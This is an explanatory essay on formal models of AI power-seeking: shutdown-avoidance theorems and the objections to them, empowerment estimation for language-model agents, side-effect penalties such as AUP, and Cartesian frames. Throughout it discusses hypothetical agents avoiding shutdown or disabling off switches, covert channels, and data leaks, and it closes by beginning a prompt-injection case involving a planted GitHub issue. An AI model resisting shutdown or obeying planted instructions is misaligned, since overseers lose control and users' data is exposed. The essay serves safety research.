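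That result requires rewards that are never negative, which Krakovna and Kramar list among their assumptions. If rewards range from −1 to 1, all three rooms have negative rewards in one draw out of eight, and shutting down is then usually the best move because it avoids further losses. The share therefore depends on where the modeller sets zero on the reward scale. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best move when rewards continue forever, but it can when shutdown ends them.

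Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training selects it at random from the goals that fit the training data. They present both assumptions as open to investigation. The second is especially strong, because one goal can be easier to learn than another that fits the same data.

Turner has since become more cautious about treating the reward function as the agent's goal, as *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* does. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reinforcement learning, or training by numerical rewards, does not in general produce agents that seek reward. The training algorithm uses rewards to adjust the network, which strengthens whatever computations led to them. A trained agent may pursue something else, or may not have a goal in the form of a reward function. Turner and Tadepalli repeat the warning, though they speculate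 that different rewards would still produce different internal goals.

Turner now thinks that the theorems are informative about agents that plan for their own goals using their own internal categories. This weakens the earlier reply to ofer. Designers can decide what the robot's camera registers, but they do not directly decide which distinctions its plans will depend on. A robot might see nine messages and treat them all as "off", or see one kind of room and plan many different things to do there. An analyst would have to find the agent's categories by studying it after training.

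### Options that power does not rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a more general version of the claim. In the model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. The agent's strategy determines a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that an observer knows almost nothing about its goal. The observer must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of goals, and assume only that the agent is not indifferent to everything.

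In Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. An agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose the position with more power in this sense. Tarsney also defines a stronger relation, in which the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Under this relation, any agent that is not indifferent to everything will choose the more powerful position. In two further definitions, the observer can relabel the outcomes before comparing the sets, as Turner and colleagues do.

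Comparing sets without relabelling is less sensitive to the level of detail. Suppose the corridor also has an off switch, with the same nine messages. From the corridor, the robot can then reach every outcome it could have reached by switching off at once, as well as the rooms. This is true whether the model records nine messages or none. Entering the corridor is therefore at least as good in every draw, provided that passing through it doesn't reduce the reward. The comparison would still fail if the model included an action log, because the log distinguishes switching off now from switching off later.

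Such clear cases are rare, since most real choices close off some possibilities. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one an agent with an unknown goal is likelier to choose. The proof compares two positions, which can be adapted to the robot's four end states:

- a "veto" lets the robot exclude one end state, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3;
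- a "boost" lets the robot raise the probability of one end state to 1/2, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/6.

If a robot dislikes one end state and is fully satisfied with the other three, the veto guarantees it a satisfactory result, while the boost gives it at most a 5/6 chance of one. A robot that values only one end state would choose the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Tarsney calls the first type of agent easy to please and the second hard to please. Without some idea of which type is more common, the observer cannot say which position is more powerful in a sense that predicts behaviour.

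POWER does compare the two positions, because its formula includes a distribution of goals. With independent uniform rewards, the veto and the boost both give an expected value of exactly 0.6. This tie results from the uniform distribution, and many individual agents would still strongly prefer one position to the other.

The gap in the ranking matters less if an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better, whatever the agent's goal, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of such power. It may reveal little about agents in a world of many competitors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want.

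### What the theorems do not show

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks whether these results support the fear that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity. That fear depends on the strong premise that many kinds of agent would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad objects that the theorems of Turner and colleagues are instead about agents keeping their options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. The robot that walks into room B keeps itself running without harming anyone. Tarsney likewise notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's, and leaves open when it would.

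Thorstad's next objection is that the choice of states poses a dilemma. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. In each state, the agent might count a different number of sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then apparently solve the shutdown problem by giving agents many ways to be harmless. The nine messages work the same way on a smaller scale.

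Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but then the danger would be easy to remove. Or they could reply that an intelligent agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but argues that defenders who make it must give up the counting argument. If nine or nine million dream states deserve no more weight than one, then we cannot conclude that agents will avoid shutdown because it is only one state.

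A defender can still say that agents are more likely to care which room they enter than how many sheep they count. This is plausible for many useful goals, such as cleaning a particular room, and it would explain why the first row of the table above models the robot better than the second. But this defence then relies on a judgement about which differences matter to likely goals, and the number of states only reflects that judgement.

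Thorstad also questions the step from rearranged goals to real behaviour. Suppose a person can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values makes the person a robber, so half the arrangements favour crime. If the options also include blackmail and murder, three quarters of the arrangements do. But listing more options does not make the person more dangerous. That depends on how they came to have their values, which the theorems do not model.

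The objection is sound against anyone who reads 3/4 as the probability that a real agent will avoid shutdown, but it does not show that this probability is low. Thorstad expects reasonable, if imperfect, training to teach a superintelligent agent that eliminating itself is better than disempowering humanity, but that prediction needs its own evidence. Turner and colleagues grant that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may still be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. The swaps can help a designer look for errors in the reward. Each one identifies a specific change, such as giving room A the reward intended for Off, that would make a robot built to switch itself off walk into the corridor instead.

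## Empowerment and side-effect penalties

Turner's POWER requires a distribution of goals, and the argument over action logs was largely about which distribution to use. Empowerment is an older measure of an agent's options that doesn't require any goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as something that any animal or robot might usefully seek. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Players of the board game Othello tend to do better when they have more moves available. But counting the available moves can mislead, because several moves may have the same result.

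Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the agent's actions as a message and its later sensor reading as the signal that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E = max I(A; S)

Empowerment is the maximum of the mutual information I between A, a sequence of n actions, and S, the sensor reading n steps later, over all ways of choosing the actions at random. Mutual information is the average number of bits of information about A that can be obtained from S. In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions produces one reading, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce. Variation in the readings that the agent does not control does not increase its empowerment. For example, if a machine puts a robot on a random square regardless of what the robot does, the robot's empowerment is zero.

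Someone still has to decide which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or right hand. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page matters, but different results if the reader's sense of which hand moved also counts. They count only what the agent itself perceives. Their definition also lets the designer replace the final sensor reading with a sequence of readings, or include the agent's memory.

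### Nine squares and several sensors

Suppose a robot lives on a 3-by-3 grid. At each step it can stay put or move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. If its sensor registers the square it occupies, one step from the centre can produce five readings, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits. One step from a corner can produce only three readings, so its empowerment there is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. This matches the intuition that a robot in a corner has fewer options.

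A sensor that reads only the column cannot distinguish "up", "down" and "stay", so empowerment at the centre falls to 1.58 bits. A sensor that records both the square and the chosen action gives 2.32 bits everywhere, because it records even moves blocked by a wall. Empowerment is then no longer lower in a corner, just as an action log removed the robot's tendency to avoid shutdown in Turner's model.

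| What the sensor registers | From the centre | From a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Column after one step | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Square after one step | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Square and action after one step | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Square after two steps | 3.17 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Both squares visited in two steps | 4.39 bits | 3.46 bits |
| Square after four steps | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

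The difference between centre and corner also disappears in the last row, even though that row has no action log, because four steps are enough to reach any square from any other. An analyst therefore has to choose how far ahead to look as well as what to register. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) scores the whole sequence of states, as in the fifth row.

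A coarse sensor can also hide differences by reaching its limit. In one experiment, Klyubin and colleagues gave an agent a sensor with 16 possible readings, so it could register at most 4 bits. With short moves, the agent scored 4 bits at three of six starting places and about 2.8 at the other three. When they allowed longer jumps, it scored 4 bits at all six.

Empowerment also depends on how actions are defined. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, object that it is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". For example, if the robot's software lets it choose any destination and counts the whole trip as one action, one-step empowerment is 3.17 bits in every square, even though the robot can reach the same places as before.

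### Estimating empowerment from text

*Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that calculating empowerment is slow even for ordinary robots. Language-model agents add another difficulty, because they observe text and the same situation can be described in many ways. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces a method called EELMA to deal with this.

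EELMA estimates "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information between the actions an agent actually takes and a state some random number of steps later. Klyubin and colleagues instead measured what an agent could do. The difference matters for safety because an agent can have a low effective empowerment score and still be powerful. If it always takes the same action in a given situation, its effective empowerment there is zero, however much damage its other options could do.

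The method works from records of an agent's runs:

1. A language model converts each observation and action into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, which should be similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. One network learns to score how well the current observation predicts a later one. A second score also takes the action into account.
3. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action reveals about the later observation.

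Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of two puzzles for which they could calculate the correct values. In one, the agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with boxes. The other is the Tower of Hanoi, in which it moves four disks between three rods. The estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the correct values, where 1 would mean that both ranked the states in the same order.

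A language model then reworded the descriptions. Direct counting treats each new wording as a new state, which reduced its average empowerment estimate on the grid from 0.134 bits to 0.011. If a wording occurs only once, the data contain only one action for that state and no others to compare it with. Extra detail thus reduced empowerment almost to zero here, whereas recording actions on the 3-by-3 grid increased it. EELMA gave 0.155 bits on the reworded grid, close to the correct value. The results for the Tower of Hanoi are mixed. EELMA's errors for individual states were much smaller than those of direct counting, but in a separate comparison, rewording cut EELMA's average estimate from 0.223 bits to 0.025, when the correct value was 0.295.

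More realistic tests used WebArena, a set of copied websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. The tests compared four models from 2024 and 2025, and agents earned more reward for succeeding in fewer steps. On three of the four sites, estimated empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward. On the shopping site there was no clear relation, perhaps because the agents had trouble reasoning about prices rather than reaching pages. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though the best of five simpler measures reached only 0.16.

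Two failures show how the choice of outcomes can distort the score. On the copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test site in 43 of 106 runs, often for the real Reddit. The variety of outside pages raised its estimated empowerment even though it was failing its tasks. In the retail part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time. The smaller models made up invalid tool calls, which produced varied error messages, and EELMA counted this variety as influence.

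Both results are errors if the goal is to predict task success. For a safety team, however, the high score in the Reddit case is a useful warning that the agent had left its test site. The result in the error-message case is harder to defend, since the extra variety gave the agent no useful control.

Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA could detect an agent gaining new access. They changed a WebArena site so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and invalid attempts scored −0.094. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative score must include estimation error. Nobody had labelled logging in as important or rewarded it. The result is promising for monitoring, but it comes from one kind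 of action on one site.

### Counting the states an agent cuts off

Researchers have also used measures of an agent's options to discourage it from damaging its surroundings while it works. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that penalising any loss of empowerment would miss some damage, because empowerment measures how many futures an agent can choose among, regardless of which futures they are. If a robot destroys a plate of sushi and puts a vase in its place, it may have as many options as before.

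Their alternative, relative reachability, compares the agent's options state by state:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In this formula, s is the agent's current state and s′ is a baseline, such as the state it would be in if it had done nothing. The sum runs over every state x in the set S, which contains |S| states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version for a deterministic world, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can ever reach x from s and 0 otherwise. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but cannot reach from s. During training, the designer subtracts a multiple of this penalty from the agent's reward.

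Suppose a cleaning robot can put a room's furniture into any of 10 layouts, and the room contains a vase that is either intact or broken, so the model has 20 states. Breaking the vase makes the 10 states in which it is intact unreachable, so the penalty is 10/20, or 0.5. Moving the furniture carries no penalty, because the robot can move it back.

If the model records only the layout, breaking the vase also carries no penalty. Adding the wrong variable causes the opposite problem, penalizing harmless moves. Suppose the model also records 100 levels of carpet wear, every move the robot makes permanently adds one level, and a single move can lead to any layout, with or without breaking the vase. Each harmless move then makes 20 of the 2,000 states unreachable and carries a penalty of 0.01.

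| What the model records | States | Penalty for breaking the vase on the first move | Penalty for a harmless move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Layout and vase | 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Layout, vase and carpet wear | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Fifty ordinary moves then incur the same penalty as breaking the vase, so a robot that needs them for its task may do better by staying still. The third model contains no false statement, because the carpet does wear out, but it wrongly gives a trivial permanent change the same kind of weight as a broken vase.

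Krakovna and colleagues designed their penalty, relative reachability, to grow with the damage. An earlier kind of penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so it was the same whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. In their test with a box, this earlier penalty did not discourage the agent from pushing the box into a corner, where it would be stuck. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route and pushed the box somewhere it could still be moved.

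How fast the penalty grows depends on how the model describes the damage. If a room has 100 vases and the model records the condition of each one, there are 2^100 possible combinations. Breaking the first vase makes half of them unreachable, breaking the second removes another quarter, and so on, so the penalty for breaking all 100 is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. If the vases are interchangeable and the model records only how many are intact, there are 101 states, and each broken vase adds 1/101 to the penalty. The coarser model gives the more sensible penalty here, because breaking all 100 vases is penalized 100 times as much as breaking one.

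The baseline also affects what the agent learns. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the present with the starting state, their agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it. When they compared the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. They avoided these problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step and following the later effects of both.

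The exact method requires computing how reachable every state is from every other, which is impractical outside small grids. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a few representative states, giving some states more weight, or counting a state as partly reachable if the agent can reach something similar. Each option requires further judgements about detail. With their similarity formula, if the distance measure puts a broken vase only 0.1 from an intact one, the penalty for breaking it falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. A measure that compares camera images pixel by pixel might easily understate the distance like this when the vase is small.

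### Replacing the list of states with goals

*Conservative Agency* introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of a list of states. The agent does not have to pursue these goals. It loses reward when an action changes how well it could pursue them. In a later form of the method, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

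R is the reward for the task, n is the number of auxiliary goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. ∅ is the action of doing nothing. If each state has its own auxiliary goal that rewards only reaching that state, the method becomes a form of relative reachability.

AUP penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. In a small test by Krakovna and colleagues, using one of their baselines, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it covered any change.

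The length of the comparison also matters. In an example from *Conservative Agency*, an agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch, and one auxiliary goal gives it 1 point for every step it remains on. If it disables the switch at the first step, the difference in a one-step comparison is only 1 point, because an agent that waited could still disable the switch at the second step. Comparing with actual shutdown gives a difference of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 points at the discount rate Turner and colleagues used in their experiments (γ = 0.996). They therefore also tested versions that compare longer periods of inaction.

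On their small grids, Turner and colleagues created the auxiliary goals by assigning random numbers to the states. Five such goals were enough to avoid the side effect in one test, although none was designed to protect the object at risk. They took this as evidence that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. If so, a method that protects a few arbitrary goals will often protect the one the designers forgot to specify.

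### The SafeLife experiments

Those grids had only dozens of states. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley had described a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid, creating or destroying cells for reward, and can easily disturb patterns unrelated to its task. Wainwright and Eckersley concluded that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments like this.

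Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, addressed the problem with a single auxiliary goal. Their agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. They used the images it saw to train an encoder, a network that compresses each image into one number, and made that number the auxiliary reward. A second network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action. The agent then trained on its real task with the AUP penalty.

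The researchers scored side effects by how far the final arrangement of green cells differed from what it would have been without the agent. The agent's task reward ignored green cells. The table compares AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward, compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
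| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create gray cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These reductions are substantial for a penalty with no instruction about green cells. However, the researchers tested the agents in their training environments, and the results varied with the set of environments.

They also tried a simpler penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state. Where little moved on its own, this penalty often prevented more side effects than AUP, but the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. The penalty weighted every changed cell equally, including cells the agent had not changed, much like the model that recorded carpet wear.

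Adding detail to the auxiliary goals did not reliably help. In most settings, an encoder that produced more numbers led to more side effects, apparently because the resulting goals were harder to learn. Using four or eight goals also worked worse than using one, which surprised Turner and colleagues because extra goals had reduced side effects on the small grids. When they built the goal from a random combination of image values, without a trained encoder, the agent trained to remove red cells caused as many side effects as PPO.

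### Whether goals remove the choice of detail

*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2019) argues that the impact of a change in the world's state, such as a broken vase, lies primarily in how it affects what somebody can achieve. On this view, the designer only needs goals that become harder to achieve when something important breaks, rather than a list of important objects or a measure of how similar two rooms are.

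The SafeLife results support this advantage, but the penalty still depends on which features the goals include. In the room with 10 layouts and a vase, a goal that depends only on the layout gives no penalty for breaking the vase, whereas a goal that gives 1 point for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one gives a penalty of 1 per step, before multiplying by λ.

Random goals avoid this choice only if somebody has already chosen the states. Suppose each goal assigns each of the 20 states an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a patient agent would settle in the best state it can reach. The best reachable reward averages 20/21 before the vase breaks and 10/11 afterwards, when only 10 states are reachable, so the average loss is about 0.043. If the model also records 1,000 patterns of dust, which the robot can rearrange freely, there are 20,000 reachable states before the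 break and 10,000 after it, and the average loss falls to about 0.00005. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 in both models, because breaking the vase cuts off half the states.

A designer could raise λ to compensate, but would first have to notice that the dust had weakened the penalty. In SafeLife, the encoder made this less of a problem by reducing each image to one number. The images, the random exploration and the encoder's training then determined the level of detail. No auxiliary goal could have protected the green cells if the images had contained no information about them.

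*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the values of auxiliary goals with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. λ no longer has to be set by hand, but someone still has to supply the scores and decide which outcomes are undesirable.

AUP is most likely to miss effects that don't change the agent's own prospects. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli acknowledge that distant effects may not change an agent's auxiliary values. Suppose the firm's mail assistant has auxiliary goals that depend only on its own files and inbox. Sending the payroll data to Bob changes neither, so AUP barely penalises it. Relative reachability would penalise the message if the model included what Bob knows, because the assistant could never return to a state in which he had not seen the data.

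## What an agent can ensure and observe at two levels of description

Empowerment and the side-effect penalties can change when an analyst adds or merges states, even if the agent stays the same. Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames lets an analyst prove which conclusions about an agent survive such a change. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* gives the example of an AI that receives a number and must say whether it is prime. Working out the answer uses a lot of energy and heats the machine. The AI can observe whether the number is prime, in the theory's sense of "observe", if the model leaves out the heat but not if the model includes it.

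### Options, environments and outcomes

A Cartesian frame has three parts: a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a table that gives the outcome of each pair of options. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) writes a · e for the outcome when the agent picks a and the environment picks e. An option can be a whole strategy, such as "carry an umbrella only if it rains", and an outcome can be a whole history of the world. The theory describes what the agent could do and does not predict what it will do.

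In one of Garrabrant's examples, the agent sees the weather before deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in rain | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in sun | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

Let S be a set of outcomes, such as all those in which the agent has an umbrella. The agent can

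- **ensure** S if some row lies entirely inside S;
- **prevent** S if some row lies entirely outside S;
- **control** S if it can both ensure and prevent it;
- **observe** S if, for any two rows a₀ and a₁, there is a row a that matches a₀ wherever a's own outcome is in S, and matches a₁ everywhere else.

This agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because the first row ensures it and the second prevents it. It can also observe rain, because combining the rain entry from any row with the sun entry from any other always gives a row already in the table. An agent that must decide before seeing the weather has only the first two rows. It still controls the umbrella, but it cannot observe rain, because it has no row for "carry only in rain".

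To observe something in this sense is to be able to make one's behaviour depend on it, which has some odd consequences. An agent with a single option observes everything, since it has no two different rows to combine. And no agent can observe what it controls. If an agent controls S, then in any column some row a₀ has an outcome outside S and some row a₁ has one inside. Observing S would require a row a that matches a₀ in that column if a's own outcome there is inside S, and matches a₁ if it is outside. But a₀'s outcome is outside S and a₁'s is inside, so no such row can exist.

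### One meteor removes all control

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* adds a third column to the umbrella table, in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born. Every row has the outcome "meteor" in that column. The agent can no longer ensure that it has an umbrella, only that it has one or the meteor strikes. Every set of outcomes it can ensure now includes the meteor, and every set it can prevent excludes it. The agent therefore controls no sets of outcomes, whereas it controlled four without the meteor.

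An operation called "assume" restores the control by deleting columns. If we assume there is no meteor, we delete the third column and get the original table back. The deletion is harmless as long as whoever uses the result knows about it.

The example shows how the word "control" can mislead in safety work. Suppose we model the open firm's mail assistant and include a column for a power cut that stops all mail. The assistant then cannot ensure that Bob receives the payroll data, so by definition it does not control whether he does, even though it can send him the data whenever the power is on. Ensuring, like a must-transition, requires success in every case, so it is the right test of an overseer's power but not of the assistant's. To show that the assistant is harmless, an analyst has to check that the bad outcome appears nowhere in the table.

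### The prime-number table

The AI in Garrabrant's example has six strategies. It can compute the answer and report it truthfully or falsely. It can give either answer without computing it, which keeps the machine cold. Or it can waste energy and then give either answer. The table shows whether the AI's answer is right or wrong, first in a description that includes the machine's heat and then in one that leaves it out.

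| Strategy | Prime, with heat | Not prime, with heat | Prime, no heat recorded | Not prime, no heat recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, answer correctly | Right, hot | Right, hot | Right | Right |
| Compute, answer incorrectly | Wrong, hot | Wrong, hot | Wrong | Wrong |
| Don't think, say "prime" | Right, cold | Wrong, cold | Right | Wrong |
| Don't think, say "not prime" | Wrong, cold | Right, cold | Wrong | Right |
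| Waste energy, say "prime" | Right, hot | Wrong, hot | Right | Wrong |
| Waste energy, say "not prime" | Wrong, hot | Right, hot | Wrong | Right |

The coarse model leaves out heat, so the last two strategies duplicate the two before them. The four that remain cover every combination of right and wrong answers. Any two of them can therefore be combined into a third, which means the AI can observe whether the number is prime.

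Primality is not observable in the fine model. For it to be observable, the model would need a row that combines the two strategies that involve no thinking, saying "prime" for primes and "not prime" for other numbers while the machine stays cold. No row does this. An AI that computes the answer is right in both cases, but the machine is hot, so its outcomes match neither of the original strategies.

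Of the 36 ordered pairs of strategies, 18 have no combined row, and each of those includes at least one cold strategy. Without its two cold strategies, the AI could observe primality even with the heat recorded, because the other four strategies contain all their own combinations. Adding the cold strategies therefore removes an observation. In an attack graph without negative conditions, by contrast, giving an intruder another kind of attack never reduces what the intruder can reach.

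### What survives a change of detail

Let p be the mapping from fine outcomes to coarse ones, which here deletes the heat. We coarsen a frame by applying p to every entry of the table, without changing the agent's or environment's options. Let T be any set of coarse outcomes, and let S be the set of fine outcomes that p sends into T. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* states two results about S and T, both with short proofs.

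**The agent can ensure T in the coarse model exactly when it can ensure S in the fine one.** By the definition of S, an outcome a · e is in S exactly when p(a · e) is in T, so a row lies entirely inside S exactly when its coarse version lies entirely inside T. The same argument works for rows entirely outside S, so the result also holds for preventing and controlling.

**If the agent can observe S in the fine model, it can observe T in the coarse one.** For any two rows a₀ and a₁, the fine model has a row a that matches a₀ inside S and a₁ outside it. Equal outcomes stay equal after we apply p, so the coarse version of a matches the coarse versions of a₀ and a₁ in the same places.

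The converse of the second result is false, because two different outcomes can become equal when p deletes a detail. The prime-number table is a counterexample.

The first result is stronger than any available for the merged states of Clarke and colleagues, where merging green and yellow produced a model in which the traffic light could stay off red forever. Merging states partway through a process, as their method does, can join the start of one real history to the end of another. A Cartesian frame treats each complete history as a single outcome, so coarsening relabels histories without creating new ones.

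This accuracy requires a very large table. An agent that reads ten yes-or-no facts and then takes one of two actions has 2^1024 strategies, or about 10^308. Coarsening helps a little, because it creates duplicates that the analyst can delete without affecting what the agent can ensure or observe. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of an agent that may ask for chocolate and otherwise gets whichever fruit is available, an apple or an orange. If the model records only how much the agent enjoys the snack, and it likes both fruits equally, the four environments reduce to two, one with chocolate available and one without.

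### Which questions to ask of a coarse model

An analyst who wants to know whether the AI can guarantee a right answer can leave out the heat, because "Compute, answer correctly" guarantees one in both models. But the coarse model can't express whether the AI can guarantee both a right answer and a cold machine. In the fine model, the AI can't guarantee both, since neither strategy that keeps the machine cold gives the right answer for both kinds of number.

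The AI also controls the heat. Four strategies make the machine hot and two keep it cold, so the AI could send one bit to anyone with a thermometer. This is the kind of covert channel that Miller and Shapiro excluded from their analysis of capability systems. The first result does not cover this channel, because no set of coarse outcomes corresponds to "hot".

Leaving out the heat can also hide which of two options is better, because the coarse model doesn't distinguish saying "prime" without thinking from saying "prime" after wasting energy. Garrabrant and colleagues connect this kind of difficulty with the statistician Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds, which is about what guarantees that the best act in a simplified decision problem is also the best in a more detailed one. The result about ensuring doesn't provide that guarantee, since it concerns what an agent can bring about and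 not which option is best.

Claims about what an agent can observe need more care than claims about what it can ensure. Suppose the number is prime exactly when Alice's salary is above 50,000, and replace the heat with an entry in the file server's access log. The mail assistant can read the payroll file and tell Bob the truth, or guess without reading it. In the model with the log, the assistant "cannot observe" Alice's salary, because it can't be right every time without leaving an entry. This doesn't mean the salary is safe, since the assistant can still read the file. The assistant can ensure that Bob hears the truth whether or not the model includes the log.

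A rule is therefore safer when it is stated in terms of outcomes, such as "Bob never learns the salary", than in terms of what the assistant can observe. A question about outcomes has the same answer in both models whenever the coarse model can express it. This includes the check for harmlessness, because a coarse outcome appears in the table exactly when at least one of its fine versions does.

### A withdrawn claim and some open problems

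The first version of Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, contained a mistake about what happens when one agent gains access to two sets of options. It claimed that an agent that can choose which of two games to play controls only what it could control in one game or the other. The commenter Ramana Kumar found a counterexample with two outcomes, which we can call "server on" and "server off":

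| | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Tool 1, option a | Off | On |
| Tool 1, option b | On | On |
| Tool 2, option a | On | Off |
| Tool 2, option b | Off | Off |

Tool 1 can ensure that the server is on but not that it is off. Tool 2 has the opposite limitation, so neither tool alone controls the server. An agent that can pick either tool can ensure either outcome and therefore controls the server. Garrabrant agreed, deleted the claim and remarked on "the danger of 'Trivial' proofs". An early version of the theory had covered only ensuring, for which the corresponding claim is usually true. The results about coarsening concern a single frame and do not depend on the deleted claim, but the example shows why it is unsafe to check an agent's tools one at a time.

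Time is harder to include because a frame represents "push the button every day for five years" as one option, so it does not directly show what the agent knows on each day. Garrabrant later proposed a way to recover this information. Suppose Yosef picks a binary digit, Zoe picks a second, and Yosef picks a third. In the full table, Yosef cannot observe Zoe's digit because his first choice comes too early to depend on it. If we treat his first digit as part of the environment, he can observe hers when choosing the third digit. Moving forward in time like this can only reduce what an agent controls and increase what it observes.

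Garrabrant thought this gain in observation might turn out to be the same as the gain from coarsening. A commenter used the prime-number AI to argue against one way of unifying them. Treating earlier choices as part of the environment keeps the same outcomes in the table, but ignoring the heat in effect turns every cold outcome into a hot one.

Garrabrant describes logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that logic alone settles, as a major open problem for the theory. The number 91 is 7 × 13, so there is no possible world in which it is prime, but an AI that has not done the calculation may not know this. The prime-number table avoids the problem by letting the environment choose between a prime and some other number. The table would not work for an AI that always receives 91.

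The theory also lacks probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave to future work. Adding them could let an analyst assign a low probability to a meteor or a power cut instead of having to either include it or assume it away. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah described Cartesian frames as a way of thinking about agency and told readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

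Garrabrant later developed finite factored sets, the subject of AXRP's podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). The framework is meant to model how choices and guesses depend on one another, as when two chess players each try to anticipate the other's next move, without treating "belief" or "agency" as basic concepts. It represents each outcome as a unique combination of values, one for each of several factors. The factors that determine each variable are then used to infer which variables come earlier in time. Finite factored sets therefore include time from the start, whereas Garrabrant had to add it to Cartesian frames afterwards.

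## Tool-using agents: single calls, sequences and data flows

Kumar's counterexample showed that an agent with two tools can control something that neither tool controls alone. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reports a practical case on GitHub, where programmers keep their projects in public or private "repositories". The researchers set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected it to an agent running Claude 4 Opus. Anyone can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for an agent.

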